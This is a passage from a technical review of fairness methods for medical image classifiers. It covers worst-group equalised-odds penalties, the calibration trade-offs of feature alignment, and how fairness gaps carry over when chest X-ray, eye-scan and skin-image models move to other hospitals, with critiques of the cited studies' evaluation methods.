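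In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) removed half of the women with disease from the Stanford data to make base rates differ. They then trained networks whose internal features had similar distributions in women and men with the same outcome.

| | Ordinary training | Features aligned within each outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the lungs: equalised-odds gap | 0.10 | 0.02 |
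| AUC | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Calibration gap | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart: equalised-odds gap | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Calibration gap | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The calibration gap is the difference between women and men in how far the average predicted risk is from the observed rate. A gap of seven percentage points would matter to a doctor who relies on the predicted risk, but perhaps not to a hospital that only sorts X-rays into urgent and routine.

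Software extracted the labels for the Boston and Stanford X-rays from radiologists' written reports. A radiologist who checked 1,200 Boston reports for Zhang and colleagues found that the "no finding" label was correct only 64.1% of the time. It was least reliable for patients over 80 and most reliable for those aged 18 to 40. Part of the age gap may therefore come from errors in the labels, and a penalty that equalises error rates measured against those labels could still leave disease missed more often in some groups than in others.

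### Penalising the worst group in each batch

A newer penalty covers age, sex and race together. Kurian and colleagues, in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (May 2026), put all the groups into one list, so the same patient may count as a woman, as Black and as over 60. In each training batch of 64 images, the method works as follows:

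1. Among ill patients, it finds the group with the lowest mean score, where missed disease is most likely.
2. Among well patients, it finds the group with the highest mean score, where false alarms are most likely.
3. It measures how badly the scores of ill and well patients overlap in each of these two cases.
4. It adds a penalty for any overlap to the ordinary loss.

Ideally, every ill patient in the first group would score above every well patient in the batch. Checking this with the single lowest and highest scores would make training depend on two extreme patients. The method instead uses a smooth approximation, where s is a patient's log odds of illness:

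missed-disease margin = ln(sum of e^s over all well patients) + ln(sum of e^(−s) over ill patients in the chosen group)

The first term approximates the highest score among well patients. The second approximates the lowest score among the chosen ill patients, with its sign reversed. The false-alarm margin uses all ill patients and only the well patients in the second group. A "hinge" replaces negative margins with zero, so the objective is

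log loss + λ₁ × max(0, missed-disease margin) + λ₂ × max(0, false-alarm margin)

Suppose two well patients have log odds of −2 and 0, and two ill patients in the chosen group have −1 and 3. The ill patient at −1 scores below the well patient at 0, and the missed-disease margin is 0.13 + 1.02 = 1.15. If that ill patient's log odds rose to 1, the margin would fall to −0.75 and the penalty would be zero.

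In a full batch, the penalty is harder to remove because the sums grow with the number of patients. With 31 well patients all at log odds of −2 and 11 chosen ill patients all at log odds of 2, the ranking is perfect, but the margin is −4 + ln(31) + ln(11), or about 1.8, so training still pushes the scores further apart.

Despite its name, the penalty doesn't measure the gap between groups' error rates. A model that gave everyone the same score would still be penalised. Making predictions worse for a well-served group wouldn't reduce the penalty, which removes the usual incentive for levelling down. But which group looks worst in a small batch depends partly on chance, and the penalty could make the model overconfident because it pushes scores apart regardless of patients' real risks.

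Kurian and colleagues tested the penalty for detecting glaucoma in 3,300 eye scans and three conditions in 82,282 Boston chest X-rays. The table gives their disparity index, averaged over age, race and sex, and the change in AUC relative to ordinary training.

| | Eye scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.354 | 0.254 |
| Worst-group penalty | 0.226 (AUC −0.006) | 0.127 (AUC −0.007) |
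| Adversarial training | 0.290 (AUC −0.008) | 0.154 (AUC −0.010) |
| GroupDRO | 0.323 (AUC −0.011) | 0.163 (AUC −0.008) |
| Mutual-information penalty | 0.252 (AUC −0.061) | 0.165 (AUC −0.022) |

Each half of the penalty, used alone, achieved most of the improvement on the eye scans. The missed-disease half lowered the index to 0.255, and the false-alarm half lowered it to 0.248.

The index is built on ratios, which makes it hard to translate into patients:

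index = 1 − ½ × (lowest TPR / highest TPR + lowest FPR / highest FPR)

For the invented cohort's original model, the index is 1 − ½ × (0.60/0.80 + 0.10/0.20) = 0.375. FPRs of 1% and 2% would give the same index as the cohort's 10% and 20%, although the gap in false alarms would be a tenth as large. Halving the index on the chest X-rays therefore doesn't necessarily halve the gaps in percentage points. The paper doesn't give each group's error rates, so it's unclear how many more ill patients the penalised model finds in the worst-served groups.

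It also reports no calibration results and no test at an outside hospital. The chest X-rays all came from patients with at least one of the three conditions, whereas a screening model would also have to classify X-rays of healthy chests.

*Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues, 2026) also reports favourable results, from 960 models trained on skin images and the same collection of eye scans. Three existing equalised-odds penalties all offered better combinations of accuracy and fairness than ordinary training. Adding a second penalty, on differences in how much each internal feature contributes to the score, improved these combinations further.

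The second penalty addresses cancellation between features. One feature might raise women's scores by 0.3 on average while another lowers them by 0.3, so the gap in mean score is zero even though the model treats the two sexes' images differently. Adding the second penalty to one of the three original penalties cut the equalised-odds gap from 5.5 to 4.2 percentage points on skin images and from 8.3 to 6.1 on eye scans, with little change in balanced accuracy.

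However, Özbulak and colleagues tried one setting for ordinary training, five for each original penalty and 25 for each combination, then used the test data to pick the models with the smallest gaps. The best of 25 will tend to look better than the best of five even if the extra penalty does nothing. They also didn't report calibration or test the models at another site.

### Moving to another hospital

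Yang and colleagues tested their Boston models on five other X-ray collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a high AUC in Boston generally had a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For each of 16 combinations of label and protected attribute, they calculated the correlation across models between the fairness gap in Boston and the fairness gap elsewhere. The correlation was negative for five combinations and below 0.5 for another three.

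The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was highest, at 0.98, for fluid around the lungs with age as the attribute. For a collapsed lung with groups defined by sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

A gap can also appear when a model is tested at a new site. One ordinary model trained at Stanford missed disease about equally often in women and men there. In Boston, its miss rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men than it had been at Stanford.

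Since a change in base rates alone doesn't undo equalised odds, the failures suggest other differences between hospitals, such as equipment, case severity or image labelling. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) gives an example in software that outlines the heart on MRI scans. Showing the network more scans from the under-represented ethnic group narrowed the gap between groups on data like its training data, but not on external data. Most of the difference between the groups' scans lay outside the heart, and cropping the images to the heart improved results for both groups on the external data.

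In the X-ray tests, fairness carried over best to outside collections in models whose internal features contained the least information about patients' groups. Across 42 combinations of outside collection, label and attribute, Yang and colleagues found that DANN had the smallest average gap relative to the best available model. Choosing the model with the least group information in its features also worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. The published p-values are as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, but they appear to come from comparing 1,000 resamples of the same 42 results, so they greatly overstate the certainty.

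Parikh and colleagues dispute that removing group information is the right goal. Removing all of it leads to demographic parity, which conflicts with equalised odds when base rates differ. They suspect that earlier methods helped because those methods removed only part of the information. In their test on fluid in the lungs, trying to remove all group information left an equalised-odds gap of 0.05, compared with 0.02 when they aligned the features within each outcome. It also left a larger calibration gap. They didn't test the image models at a new hospital, so DANN's advantage there could still be real.

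A direct penalty on error-rate gaps has had mixed results on images from outside collections. In *SWiFT*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) briefly retrained a skin-lesion classifier in several ways, including with an ordinary penalty on gaps in mean log score. Their own method, SWiFT, uses the same penalty but mostly changes the parameters that contribute more to the gap than to accuracy. The table gives the equalised-odds gap on four outside collections.

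| Outside collection | Original network | Ordinary penalty | SWiFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick-17k (skin tone) | 0.159 | 0.131 | 0.096 |
| DDI (skin tone) | 0.113 | 0.126 | 0.064 |
| Atlas (sex) | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.010 |
| PAD-UFES-20 (sex) | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.031 |

The ordinary penalty helped only on the first collection, and its effects on the others were small compared with the variation between runs. SWiFT did better on all four without lowering the AUC. It raised the AUC from 0.59 to 0.67 on Fitzpatrick-17k and from 0.60 to 0.63 on DDI, but a model that weak would be of little use to a hospital, even if its error rates were similar across groups.

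Decision thresholds can also fail when a model moves to a new site. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), X-ray models at new sites typically kept a high TPR but produced many more false positives, and some flagged nearly everyone. A model that flags nearly everyone would come close to satisfying equalised odds, because its TPR and FPR would be near 1 in every group. A hospital that checked only the gaps between groups could therefore miss the failure.

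According to Yang and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require outside validation of clinical AI in 2024 and relied on developers' own assessments. They recommend that hospitals keep monitoring a model's performance in each group once it is in use.
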